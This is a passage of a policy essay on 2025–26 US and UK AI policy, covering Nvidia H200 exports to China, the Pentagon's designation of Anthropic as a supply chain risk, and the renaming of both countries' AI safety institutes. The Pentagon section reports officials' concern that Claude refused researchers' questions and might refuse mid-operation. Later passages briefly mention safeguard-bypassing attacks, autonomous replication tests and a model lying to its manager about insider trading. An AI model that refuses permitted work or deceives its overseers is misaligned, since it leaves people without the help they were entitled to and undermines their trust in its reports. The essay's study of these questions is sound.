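Trump then went further and allowed sales to China itself. In December 2025, after meeting President Xi Jinping, he said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a powerful chip from Hopper, the generation before Blackwell. The terms followed in January, as set out in the Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Commerce officials would judge each application separately instead of presuming refusal, and the main conditions were:

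- sales to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for use at home;
- exports could not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American buyers;
- an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips;
- the chips incurred a 25% tariff if they entered the United States on their way to China.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who oversees export controls, argued that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, had lobbied for months on similar grounds, arguing that shutting American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. They reasoned that a Chinese company that buys Nvidia chips is not buying Huawei's, and that its money helps pay for American research. By this argument, selling to an adversary can promote American dominance as much as selling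 to an ally.

The evidence since then has counted against it, mainly because Beijing did not want the chips in large numbers. In July, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). When China admitted some H200s in August, James (2026) judged in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Nvidia was too late because Chinese chips had already taken the market. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in Chinese sales of licensed Hopper products for the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to Reuters reporting cited in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

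Huang's defenders could answer that American controls, which began in 2022, led China to make its own chips, and that the sales came too late to reverse that. The evidence does not rule this out. But a policy of keeping China dependent works only if China cooperates, and in 2026 Beijing mostly declined to do so.

The choice of buyers has also drawn criticism. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation, reports that one approved customer's address was an empty building and that its owners had ties to an investment firm under American restrictions. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster.

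The administration is now also tightening controls on chip exports. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres anywhere need an American licence to use advanced chips for "significant" computing on behalf of companies with headquarters in China. Exporters need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the customer is a qualifying American company. The Commerce Department also restored its licence requirement for country groups that include Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, so it can still refuse later sales to the Gulf.

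Commerce described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is odd wording for a department's own regulation. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes the phrase as a sign that agencies were split over whether to issue the rule at all. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained the week before that Commerce was slow to restrict certain Nvidia chips, according to an Associated Press report relayed in Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The State Department also helped draft the curbs, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, although Rubio, who heads it, had wanted the world to run on American technology.

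Sales of the H200 to China therefore remain legal, but Nvidia has stopped making them. Trump met Xi again on the day the rule took effect. In an interview that week, Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Selling only chips it had already surpassed could let America keep both its market share and its lead in capability. This works only if older chips are much less useful than new ones, but a buyer with enough money can make up part of the difference by buying more of the older chips.

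### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A contract dispute has shown most clearly what dominance means to the military. In July 2025, the same month as the plan, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon later wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use them for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

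After the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March 2026, four days after announcing it publicly. Agencies use this label to keep untrusted suppliers out of government systems. It barred Anthropic's products from Pentagon contracts, including work done by other contractors.

Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It won in California in August, where the judge found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

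The government's case was about reliability. As the law firm Steptoe recounts in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), officials pointed to an agency where Claude would not answer researchers' questions, and to Anthropic's view that a potential operation would breach its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation. The majority found that fear reasonable. It also held that the law did not require Anthropic to have intended harm, though the dissenting judge thought that it did.

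One can defend the Pentagon's position without being hostile to AI safety. A commander cannot rely on a tool that may refuse an order, and many people would rather have elected officials and the law, not a private company, set the limits of military force. On this view, military superiority depends on control as well as capability, and a somewhat weaker model that always complies may be more useful in combat than a better one that may refuse.

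Other people who care about American power think the designation damages it. In October, seventeen former national security officials who had served under both parties asked the full appeals court to reconsider. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued that excluding Anthropic limits the government's access to advanced AI while it competes with China, and that the Pentagon itself remains interested in the company's Claude Mythos model for its cyber capabilities. They also argued that the designation gives other developers reason to fear losing their government business over any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes.

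In the ruling, the majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, so they did not have to decide whether limits on autonomous weapons are wise. They read ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. On 18 November, the administration urged the full court not to rehear the case, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

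### A race without a finish line

The best case for the goal begins with the fact that other countries will get their AI from somebody. Officials argued in the plan that if America failed to meet the demand, its allies would turn to its rivals and come to depend on them. A country that supplies chips, models and software to half the world has leverage over its customers, and most of America's allies would rather that country were not China. The officials also expected the leader to learn about dangers first, since the risks in American models indicate what adversaries will soon have. These arguments do not settle whether a lead makes catastrophe less likely.

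For sales to friendly countries, supporters can also argue persuasively that the different meanings of dominance reinforce one another. Sales pay for research, research produces better models, and better models attract more buyers and strengthen the armed forces. Disagreements over particular chips or contracts would then be the ordinary trade-offs of any large policy. The argument fails for China, because sales there pay for American research but also equip a rival.

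One objection to dominance as a goal is that the race for it has no finish line. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio compared it with the space race, which "we won". The United States could win that race because President Kennedy had set a specific goal, landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back, which was achieved in July 1969. No official has set such a goal for AI. "Unchallenged" dominance is even harder to achieve, because a rival can prevent it simply by continuing to compete. If the race never ends, it always remains urgent, and officials who think a safety rule would slow American companies can cite that urgency to reject the rule in any year.

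Supporters may reply that many sensible goals have no end. From 1889, for example, Britain aimed to keep a navy at least as strong as the next two combined, with no date for finishing. That is a good answer to the complaint that dominance has no finish line. But British ministers could count battleships, so they could tell when they had enough and could spend money on something else. Trump's order and the plan set no number that would let US officials do the same.

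The chip trade has produced the nearest thing to a definition of dominance. The cap on H200 sales to China, set at half of what American customers buy, implies that a two-to-one advantage in new chips of that kind is tolerable. Trump's remark about Blackwell implies a lead of two or three years. Neither figure was offered as a definition, and they measure different things, but each suggests how much of a lead is enough.

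## The British case for treating security as the core of safety

The British government had refused to sign the Paris statement partly because the statement neglected national security. Three days later, on 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the government's AI testing body, the AI Safety Institute, would be renamed the AI Security Institute. He shared some of Vance's impatience and rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" in his speech, published as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. But while Vance had asked governments to put opportunity before safety, Kyle argued that Britain would get the opportunity only if it dealt with the risks, and he presented the gravest of them as threats to national security.

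### Kyle's reasons

Kyle's plainest reason for the new name was that it described what the institute already did. In an interview that Brooksl reported for the broadcaster ITN, he said he wanted to be "honest with the public about the work we're actually doing". Since taking office the previous July, he had seen the institute test new models for chemical, biological and radiological capabilities and work with companies to reduce the dangers before release. In Munich he cited its findings that models in 2024 had for the first time performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions, and that every model it had tested was vulnerable to attacks that bypassed its safeguards. By this reasoning, the old name was too mild because it didn't indicate that government scientists were testing whether chatbots could help people make weapons.

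Kyle also said the change matched "what most people would expect an Institute like this to be doing". He repeated the point ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons science committee (Kyle, 2025). He cited no survey either time, so the claim is hard to assess. Someone who hears "AI Security Institute" might just as well expect it to protect AI systems from hackers, which is what British officials had meant by AI security in 2023.

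Kyle came close to a better argument when he said of the institute's staff, "They are not politicians – nor should they be." Experiments can show whether a model helps a novice make a nerve agent, but they cannot fully settle whether a model is unfair, because that depends partly on what fairness requires, and voters disagree about that. If the institute ruled on such questions, people who disliked its rulings might stop believing its warnings about weapons. This is a good reason to keep the institute from judging what is fair, but it could still measure how models treat different groups. When it found that a model gave different career advice to teenagers from richer and poorer families, people could accept the figures even if they disagreed about what the model should have said.

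Kyle's remaining reason was economic. "Businesses will only use these technologies if they can trust them", he said, and the faster the government could keep the country safe, the faster people would take up AI. While Vance had treated safety rules mainly as a burden on a young industry, Kyle presented testing as a condition of growth, which gives a government focused mainly on the economy a reason to fund it.

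The argument fits some hazards better than others. A bank that hesitates to use a chatbot is probably more worried that it will give customers wrong answers or treat some of them unlawfully than that it could help a terrorist. Kyle's most relevant example was a fraud in which, by his account, attackers imitated bank officials on a live video call and stole $25 million. He also said that the government could not publicly discuss the results of its tests on models from around the world, but would share them with allies. Knowing that somebody is testing may reassure companies, but they can't check the results themselves. In 2023 the UK government had promised that the institute would "make its work available to the world", with exceptions for security.

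### Crime, defence and foreign models

Kyle added or announced four kinds of work:

- a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office (the interior ministry), to study crimes such as fraud and the making of child sexual abuse images;
- assessments of the scientific abilities of frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence;
- closer work with the national security community, including the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research;
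- a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

Some of this was less new than it sounded. Officials presented the defence partnership as part of the "update", but Kyle told Onwurah that the institute would "continue" to work closely with partners across government. The founding paper of 2023 had already included open models. The new element in the testing instruction was the models' origin. "A security risk is a security risk, no matter where it comes from", Kyle said, adding that American companies had led the way in taking such risks seriously but that Britain needed to scrutinise all models. He had earlier cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of how suddenly innovation can arrive.

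The instruction was easiest to carry out for open models, because testers could download them without permission. The institute still needed the developer's consent to test closed models, and Kyle announced no power to demand access.

The criminal misuse team helps show how the government chose which risks the institute would work on. Kyle said that reports of AI-generated child abuse material found by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had quadrupled in a year, and the government already planned to make it illegal to own AI tools built to produce such images. These grave crimes are happening now, but they are not the catastrophic harms that governments discussed at Bletchley, so Kyle was not limiting the institute to the largest risks. Fraud and discrimination both already affect many people, and neither threatens the nation's survival, yet the institute took on fraud and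 gave up bias. The clearest difference between them is that fraud is committed by criminals.

### Bias and freedom of speech

The UK government's press release of 14 February, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, states that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle sometimes described this as a decision and sometimes as a fact about existing work. In Munich he said that the scientists "are not looking into freedom of speech". In his written statement to Parliament on 24 February, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said that their work "doesn't centre on" either subject and that the new name reflected priorities they had "always focussed on".

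Excluding freedom of speech was strange, because it was not one of the institute's four evaluation priorities in 2023. The closest subjects on that list were disinformation and effects on democracy. The list explicitly included bias, as "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination".

Meyer (2025) asked the government who would now monitor bias, but had received no answer when Fortune published his article, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*. Kyle answered the question on 24 February, saying his department would address bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports developing ways to reduce bias and discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which is meant to ensure that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly.

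There is a respectable case for leaving bias to existing regulators. Bias usually causes harm when an employer or a lender uses a model to make a decision, and both are already regulated. In *AI Security Institute*, a minister's reply to an MP that July, Clark (2025) restated the government's general view that expert regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use.

But neither programme, as Kyle described them, involves testing frontier models before release. The institute could do that because companies gave it early access. If a leading model favours some job applicants over others, every employer that builds on it may end up with the same bias. One test before release could catch a problem that dozens of later checks would each have to find.

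### "Won't change" and "renewed focus"

Kyle said in one sentence of the press release that the institute's work "won't change" and that a "renewed focus" would protect citizens. Officials also called the institute "revitalised" and the announcement a "reset". A minister would want to claim both continuity and change, to reassure the institute's staff and the companies that give it access while still having something new to announce in Munich.

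Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, had led the organisation since it was a taskforce. He said in the same release that "the Institute's focus from the start has been on security", and described the criminal misuse team as the next stage. The record supports his claim about emphasis, since officials put security within the institute's scope in 2023 and its first priorities for misuse were chemical, biological and cyber capabilities.

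The record contradicts him on scope, because the institute's remit extended beyond security. The UK government announced the institute in 2023 in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, saying it would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. The institute then hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, as research director to lead its work on societal impacts. In 2024 the department announced a grants programme in the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* to "broaden the Institute's remit" to "systemic AI safety", the study of how society can limit AI's effects and adapt to them. One eligible idea was to curb fake images on the platforms that spread them instead of in the models that make them.

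McKeon (2025), in *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*, contrasts Kyle's promise with Rishi Sunak's 2023 remarks about social harms. The promise is believable for scientists who were already testing whether models could help with weapons or cyber attacks, since they could carry on as before, but much less so for anyone studying bias.

The announcement is less clear about what the institute dropped besides bias. Meyer wrote that the institute was "no longer keeping an eye on societal risks" and no longer seemed to focus on AI "running amok". Both statements go further than the press release, in which officials did not say whether the institute would still study manipulation, psychological harm or effects on democracy. In his speech and letter, Kyle still included risks that come from the models themselves. *AI Security Institute* (Lloyd, 2025), a minister's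 answer in the House of Lords that October, lists the institute's subjects as cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and risks from autonomous systems. Lloyd did not mention effects on society, but she offered the list as a set of examples, and the institute's publications are better evidence of what its staff went on to study.

### Growth as a motive

Kyle's reasons do not explain why he acted in February 2025, or why he mentioned freedom of speech. Observers have suggested that he was serving the government's growth agenda, helping to secure a deal with Anthropic or pleasing Washington.

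Growth is the best documented of these motives, because Kyle stated it himself. He opened his statement to Parliament with the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). The entrepreneur Matt Clifford had written the plan at Kyle's request, and the government had published it on 13 January. Clifford wanted at least twenty times more public computing capacity for AI research by 2030, special zones with faster planning approval for data centres, rapid adoption of AI across public services, and support for British companies at the frontier. The risks of investing too little seemed to him much greater than those of investing too much.

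Some politicians concluded that the government had sidelined safety in favour of growth. In March 2026, the Liberal Democrat peer Earl Russell told the House of Lords that ministers had "conspicuously rebranded" the institute while shifting their language from safety to growth (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

Yet Clifford did not ask for this. He counted Britain's leadership on AI safety, through the institute, among the national strengths that made his ambitions credible. His twenty-third recommendation was to "continue to support and grow the AI Safety Institute", including its research on "societal resilience", and he also wanted to expand its grants for systemic safety. He pointed out that good rules can produce growth, as they had for financial technology start-ups and the British cyber security industry. In a response published the same day, the UK government agreed to the recommendation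 and said it intended to establish the institute in law, but a month later it renamed the institute and ruled out work on bias.

The plan therefore explains why Kyle presented testing as good for the economy, but not why he preferred "security" to "safety". People who wanted faster adoption were not especially pleased either. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, a statement for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Bhatti complained that the government was "doubling down" on narrow risks. She would have preferred an "AI Solutions Institute" that spread good practice in using AI.

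Concern about investment may also have contributed indirectly to the institute's change of name, though no minister has given it as a reason. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised to regulate the handful of companies building the most powerful models, and Ritchie and colleagues suggest that fear of losing overseas investment, especially American, may have delayed the legislation. In Munich, Kyle took care to say that the institute's testing was "not a barrier to market access". Investors might have taken "safety" as a promise of regulation more readily than "security".

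### The Anthropic agreement

Kyle and Dario Amodei signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) on 13 February, and the government announced it in the same press release as the institute's new name. The government and Anthropic agreed to explore how AI could improve public services and to continue the institute's joint research with the company on security risks. The agreement is voluntary and not legally binding. The memorandum already uses the name AI Security Institute, so Kyle had settled on the name before he spoke in Munich.

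None of these documents suggests that Anthropic asked for the change. Amodei had criticised the Paris summit the same week for neglecting severe risks, so he had no obvious wish for a weaker institute. In the release, the government also said it would seek similar agreements with other companies, and that July it published one with OpenAI, the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025).

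The agreement creates a conflict of interest. In 2023 officials had justified government testing partly on the grounds that it would be "independent of commercial pressures". Kyle's department was now asking for help from companies whose models its institute examined, and it later chose Anthropic to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, initially to advise job seekers. The memorandum includes a commitment not to prejudice procurement decisions. But the department still has a reason to stay on good terms with a company whose help it wants, and so does the institute, which needs the company's permission to test its models. These documents contain no evidence that anyone softened a test.

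### Alignment with Washington

Meyer thought the revised mission "appears to be part of" a strategy of aligning with Trump. The evidence is circumstantial. Britain and the United States had both refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit that week. Vance had used his speech there to attack censorship and ideological bias, and three days later British officials announced that their institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Freedom of speech had not been one of the institute's priorities, so it is plausible that officials mentioned it for an American audience.

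Other evidence that people cite is more about legislation than the name. Queen Mary University of London's commentary *The UK in the AI regulation debate* cites media reports that Britain's refusal to sign and its delayed AI bill were part of an effort to match American positions and avoid tariffs. In *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*, Jackson (2025) reports Onwurah's warning that the delay might reflect a wish to align with Washington. A government that delayed a bill to align with Washington might well choose a name for the same reason, but that is a further inference.

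However, Kyle had used the language of security long before Trump returned to office. After the Bletchley summit in 2023, while in opposition, he criticised Sunak for failing to act after telling the public about "national security risks which could end our way of life". He also had no American name to copy, since the US institute kept "safety" in its name until June 2025, nearly four months after the British one dropped it.

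Both accounts can be partly true. A minister who already thought of frontier AI as a security problem could have chosen that week, and added the line about free speech, because he knew how it would sound in Washington. No British official has said so, and the government's denial that it followed the Americans in Paris suggests that none would. After the American institute also changed its name, the two governments agreed in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Britain on technology that their institutes would work towards "a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation".

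## The case for keeping the American institute without the word safety

In February 2025, Peter Kyle renamed the British institute and gave it more to do. That same month, the American institute was in danger of losing most of its staff. AI companies, trade bodies and campaigners asked the Trump administration to keep it, mainly on grounds of national security and competition with China. In June the administration kept the institute but removed "safety" from its name and changed its tasks.

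### A body that Congress never created

Congress had never authorised the American institute or voted money for it. Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, worked there from April 2024 until three days before Trump's inauguration. In a March 2025 talk, *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, he described its funding as "basically couch change" from the Commerce Department's budget (Reich, 2025). He suggested that one of his main qualifications for the job was that Stanford lent him to the government for free. When Trump revoked Biden's order, he left the institute in place but removed the policy it had been set up to serve.

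Supporters had tried to prevent this by asking Congress to put the institute into law. In July 2024 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade body, organised a letter to congressional leaders. *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress* (Gastfriend, 2024) reports that more than 45 organisations signed it. ITI and ARI (2024) wrote again in October, asking Congress to act before the end of the year or "risk letting other countries write the rules". Congress did not pass the law.

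NIST's director left at the start of 2025, and Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, announced her departure in early February. On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people and that this would leave the institute "gutted". The administration was dismissing recent recruits across the government because they were the easiest employees to fire. Meyer (2025) explained in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that probation typically lasts a year and that most of the institute's staff were still on it.

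The mass dismissal did not reach the institute. On 6 March an essay republished as Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025) called the policy an "existential threat" to the institute that had not materialized. NIST fired 73 probationary staff around that time, but Reich said on 12 March that, as far as he knew, nobody had deliberately cut the institute. Most people hired under Biden still worked there, and no company had withdrawn from the voluntary testing. He worried that the cuts might "unintentionally disembowel" it. The evidence fits his account better than a planned attack on safety work, though the White House had shown little regard for the institute when it did not send the institute's staff to the Paris summit.

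### What the defenders wanted it for

One argument was that the government needs its own measurements of what AI models can do. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), in its submission to the White House on the coming action plan, wanted the institute to keep the president's staff "accurately informed" by regularly assessing how advances in AI change the risks, and to send its findings straight to the National Security Council. Without the institute, officials would depend largely on what companies chose to tell them about their products. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, another campaign group, told Meyer that the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks. He thought the savings would be trivial, which is plausible given the institute's small budget.

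Rival countries' models gave the defenders a newer argument. ARI proposed that the institute evaluate systems such as DeepSeek's R1 to measure America's lead. Anthropic asked for government capacity to test foreign and domestic models for security risks, and for the Commerce Department to preserve the institute, according to a summary of its submission, *Anthropic's Recommendations to OSTP for the U.S. AI Action Plan*. This was shrewd advice for an administration that had made dominance its goal, because an official who wants to stay ahead of China has to know how good Chinese models are, even if that official doesn't believe in catastrophic risk.

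OpenAI was more interested in dealing with a single office, and proposed one "front door" to the federal government that a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute could oversee (Fortune, 2025). Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, said in a story carried by Insurance Journal (2025) that the institute could be the main point of contact between government and industry. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Argues Case For AI-Friendly US Rules* reported that companies taking part voluntarily would in return get protection from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models. The protection from state rules would have been valuable to OpenAI because state legislators had 741 AI bills pending at the time.

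Anthropic wanted nearly the opposite. In the summary of its submission, it recommended that the government make testing before release compulsory once models reach a level of danger defined in Anthropic's own safety policy. The two companies agreed that the institute should exist but disagreed about whether it should come with more law or less. That helps explain why support for the institute was so broad, and why we can infer little from it about what its supporters thought the institute should eventually become.

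Reich gave a reason that any developer might share. If the government tests a model, the company can say that it is "not grading our own homework", which may protect it if something later goes wrong. But the institute ran a narrow range of tests and knew nothing about most ordinary uses of a model, so he also saw a danger that people could mistake its involvement for a certificate of safety. Staff were "always at pains" to say that it was not one.

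Trade bodies based their case on America's influence over technical standards. On 10 March eight organisations wrote to Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, in a letter that i2Coalition published as *Advancing American AI Leadership* (2025). They warned that downsizing NIST would weaken the American AI industry while competitors were investing in international standards. They also reminded him that NIST's AI work had begun in Trump's first term rather than under Biden. The signatories included TechNet, ARI, the Center for AI Policy and SIIA, a software industry association.

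Lutnick may not have needed much persuading from the lobbyists to protect the institute. At his confirmation hearing in January, he had praised NIST's scientists and called for a "light-touch model" in which the world follows American standards, as it had in cybersecurity.

### An awkward word

The 10 March letter never uses the word "safety" or names the AI Safety Institute. Its signatories wrote instead that they recognised "the need to shift priorities toward a security-focused approach". Eight months earlier, some of the same organisations had used the institute's full name when they asked Congress to authorise it. ARI still defended the institute by name in a separate letter to Lutnick and David Sacks, according to Axios' *Science and tech agency cuts spark industry pushback* (2025).

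*How AI safety is dying in government* (Axios, 2025) quotes a former senior Commerce official who criticized being "allergic" to the word "safety" when discussing AI. The official thought this might do little harm at first, but that losing sight of what the most powerful models could do would be dangerous later. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, had already said he would reintroduce a bill to rename the institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. Some Democrats had backed his earlier effort, so dislike of the name was not confined to Trump's circle.

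An anonymous official and a tactful letter are weak evidence of the general mood in Washington. But they fit with Vance's remark about "hand-wringing", which had made it awkward for anyone seeking the administration's favour to ask for safety. The term also covered so many harms that an official who disliked the work on one of them could easily distrust the rest. A lobbyist who mainly wanted the government to keep testing whether models could help with biological weapons must have seen little harm in giving up the word.

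It was more than a word for the institute's outside partners. More than 280 organisations had joined the institute's consortium, and each worked under a research agreement with NIST. In early March NIST sent them a revised agreement. According to a report in Wired magazine, reprinted as EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, the new version made these changes:

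- it dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of members;
- it asked members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness";
- it no longer mentioned developing tools to authenticate content, trace its origin or label it as synthetic.

Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* went further than Wired, reporting that NIST had told scientists to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives. Wired reported that NIST had removed the terms from its own list of skills, which signals what NIST wants but does not forbid anyone to study safety.

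The old agreement had encouraged researchers to look for discrimination in model outputs. Smith (2025), in *AI Bias Is Not Ideological. It's Science*, called the change short-sighted. Kyle had told the British institute not to work on bias. NIST still asked its partners to work on it, but on the kind Trump had complained about, which pulled its scientists further into politics.

The consortium kept "Safety" in its name for nearly a year after the institute had lost it. On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and told existing members to sign another amendment. Its new aims include promoting American AI technology, but some old concerns had returned because they were useful to the government's own work. One of its six groups restarts earlier work on chemical and biological security. Another, run with the research arm of the intelligence agencies, still has "Bias Effects" in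 its title and will look for ways to reduce misinformation and faulty reasoning in language models so that intelligence analysts can use them with confidence.

### Lutnick's statement of 3 June 2025

In the U.S. Department of Commerce press release *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it inside NIST. The word "safety" appears in the release only as part of the old name.

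Lutnick justified the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He didn't say who had done this or give an example. The charge does not fit the institute, which had no regulatory powers and tested models only when companies agreed. "Regulations" better describes Biden's reporting duty, which rested on a defence law, but that duty did not limit what companies could build, and Trump had already revoked it. It is less clear what Lutnick meant by "censorship". He may have meant the work on synthetic content and discrimination, which NIST had already removed from its partners' agreement.

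In his next sentence he promised that American AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". He was therefore objecting to the use of security as a pretext while keeping it as the center's main purpose, which is consistent if officials can tell a real threat from a pretext. Lutnick's department offered one criterion, telling CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

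The department gave CAISI six tasks, which compare with the institute's earlier work as follows:

| Task for CAISI | Earlier work |
|---|---|
| Develop guidelines and voluntary standards for the security of AI systems | Guidelines on a wider range of harms |
| Make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national security risks | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and tests for similar risks |
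| Develop tests with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | The TRAINS Taskforce, since November 2024 |
| Assess American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition | Not among its main tasks |
| Look for security flaws, hidden backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | Not among its main tasks |
| Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and secure American dominance of standards | Cooperation with other countries' safety institutes |

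The first three tasks largely continue the institute's earlier work. Under 2024 agreements announced in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, OpenAI and Anthropic already gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. Reich had called its relatively narrow focus on national security a "helpful feature", because a Trump official had as much reason as a Biden official to worry about biological weapons.

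The fourth and fifth tasks and the department's description of CAISI as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government gave the institute's defenders much of what they had asked for. The description is almost exactly Lehane's phrase, but that does not prove OpenAI's lobbying worked, since Lutnick might have reached the same idea himself.

The sixth task was the sharpest break, because it made a testing body an advocate as well. NIST had sought American influence over standards since a 2019 plan, but opposing other governments' rules is a diplomat's job. The task could also make the testing less useful abroad, because a foreign government that wants to know whether a Chinese model has a backdoor may hesitate to trust an office that must also help American companies prevail.

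The new remit omits several parts of the old one. In March 2024 Kelly had put reducing the risks of models and watermarking synthetic content at the centre of her plans, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. The six tasks do not include watermarking, discrimination or the network of safety institutes that the Americans had launched in November 2024. The named risks omit nuclear weapons, although the TRAINS Taskforce had covered them and CAISI must work with the Energy Department, which looks after the American nuclear arsenal. Reich recalled that the companies' original promises to the Biden administration covered tests for "autonomous replication", a model's ability to copy itself without human help. The department did not mention this or any other form of losing control.

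The words "such as" allow for risks that Lutnick's department did not name. Loss of control may be one of them, depending on what "demonstrable" means. If a risk is demonstrable when a laboratory test can produce the dangerous behaviour, a model that lies to its manager about insider trading may qualify. If the harm must already have happened, the center would also have had to ignore engineered pandemics, which the department plainly did not want.

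ARI's president, Brad Carson, welcomed the result as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). He was right about the tests for weapons and cyber attacks, which ARI had fought for. People who had valued the institute for its work on discrimination or synthetic content would not have agreed that its core mission had continued, and the arguments made in the institute's defence that spring had given Lutnick little reason to keep that work.

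Carson also said that lawmakers now had to give CAISI "sufficient resources and authority". After Lutnick's announcement it still had no basis in statute. The institute had also lacked one in February, when a memo about probationary staff nearly emptied it.

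## The critics' case that too much was given up

Brad Carson could call CAISI a continuation because he cared most about tests for weapons and cyber attacks. People with other priorities judged the 2025 changes more harshly. Some thought governments had stopped looking for unintended catastrophes. Others thought ministers had abandoned people whom AI already harms and no longer listened to the groups that speak for them. A few objected to the security emphasis itself, because it draws AI companies into defence work and encourages officials to accept risks they would never accept from a nuclear reactor or an airliner.

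A government could fully answer one of these complaints without addressing the others, and some critics would be unhappy if their allies got what they asked for. Yet commentators often merge the complaints. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), a legal commentary, describes a single "sharp turn" away from safety and towards American priorities.

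### Harm without an enemy

The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), published on the day of Kyle's Munich speech, is the best statement of the worry about catastrophe and one of the earliest. The campaign group objected that the British institute would study only harms with "a clear perpetrator", such as biological weapons, cyber attacks and fraud. It did not object to the new name, or to Washington copying it. When a model fails while running a power grid or a water system, there may be no perpetrator, and the group expected people to hand more of these decisions to AI as it improved. It compared focusing only on misuse with worrying about who is flying a plane while ignoring whether the plane is safe.

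The comparison works because aviation authorities both license pilots and certify aircraft, and doing one well does not excuse neglecting the other. The complaint also holds whatever one thinks about rivalry with China, since an unreliable system is a problem for the country that owns it.

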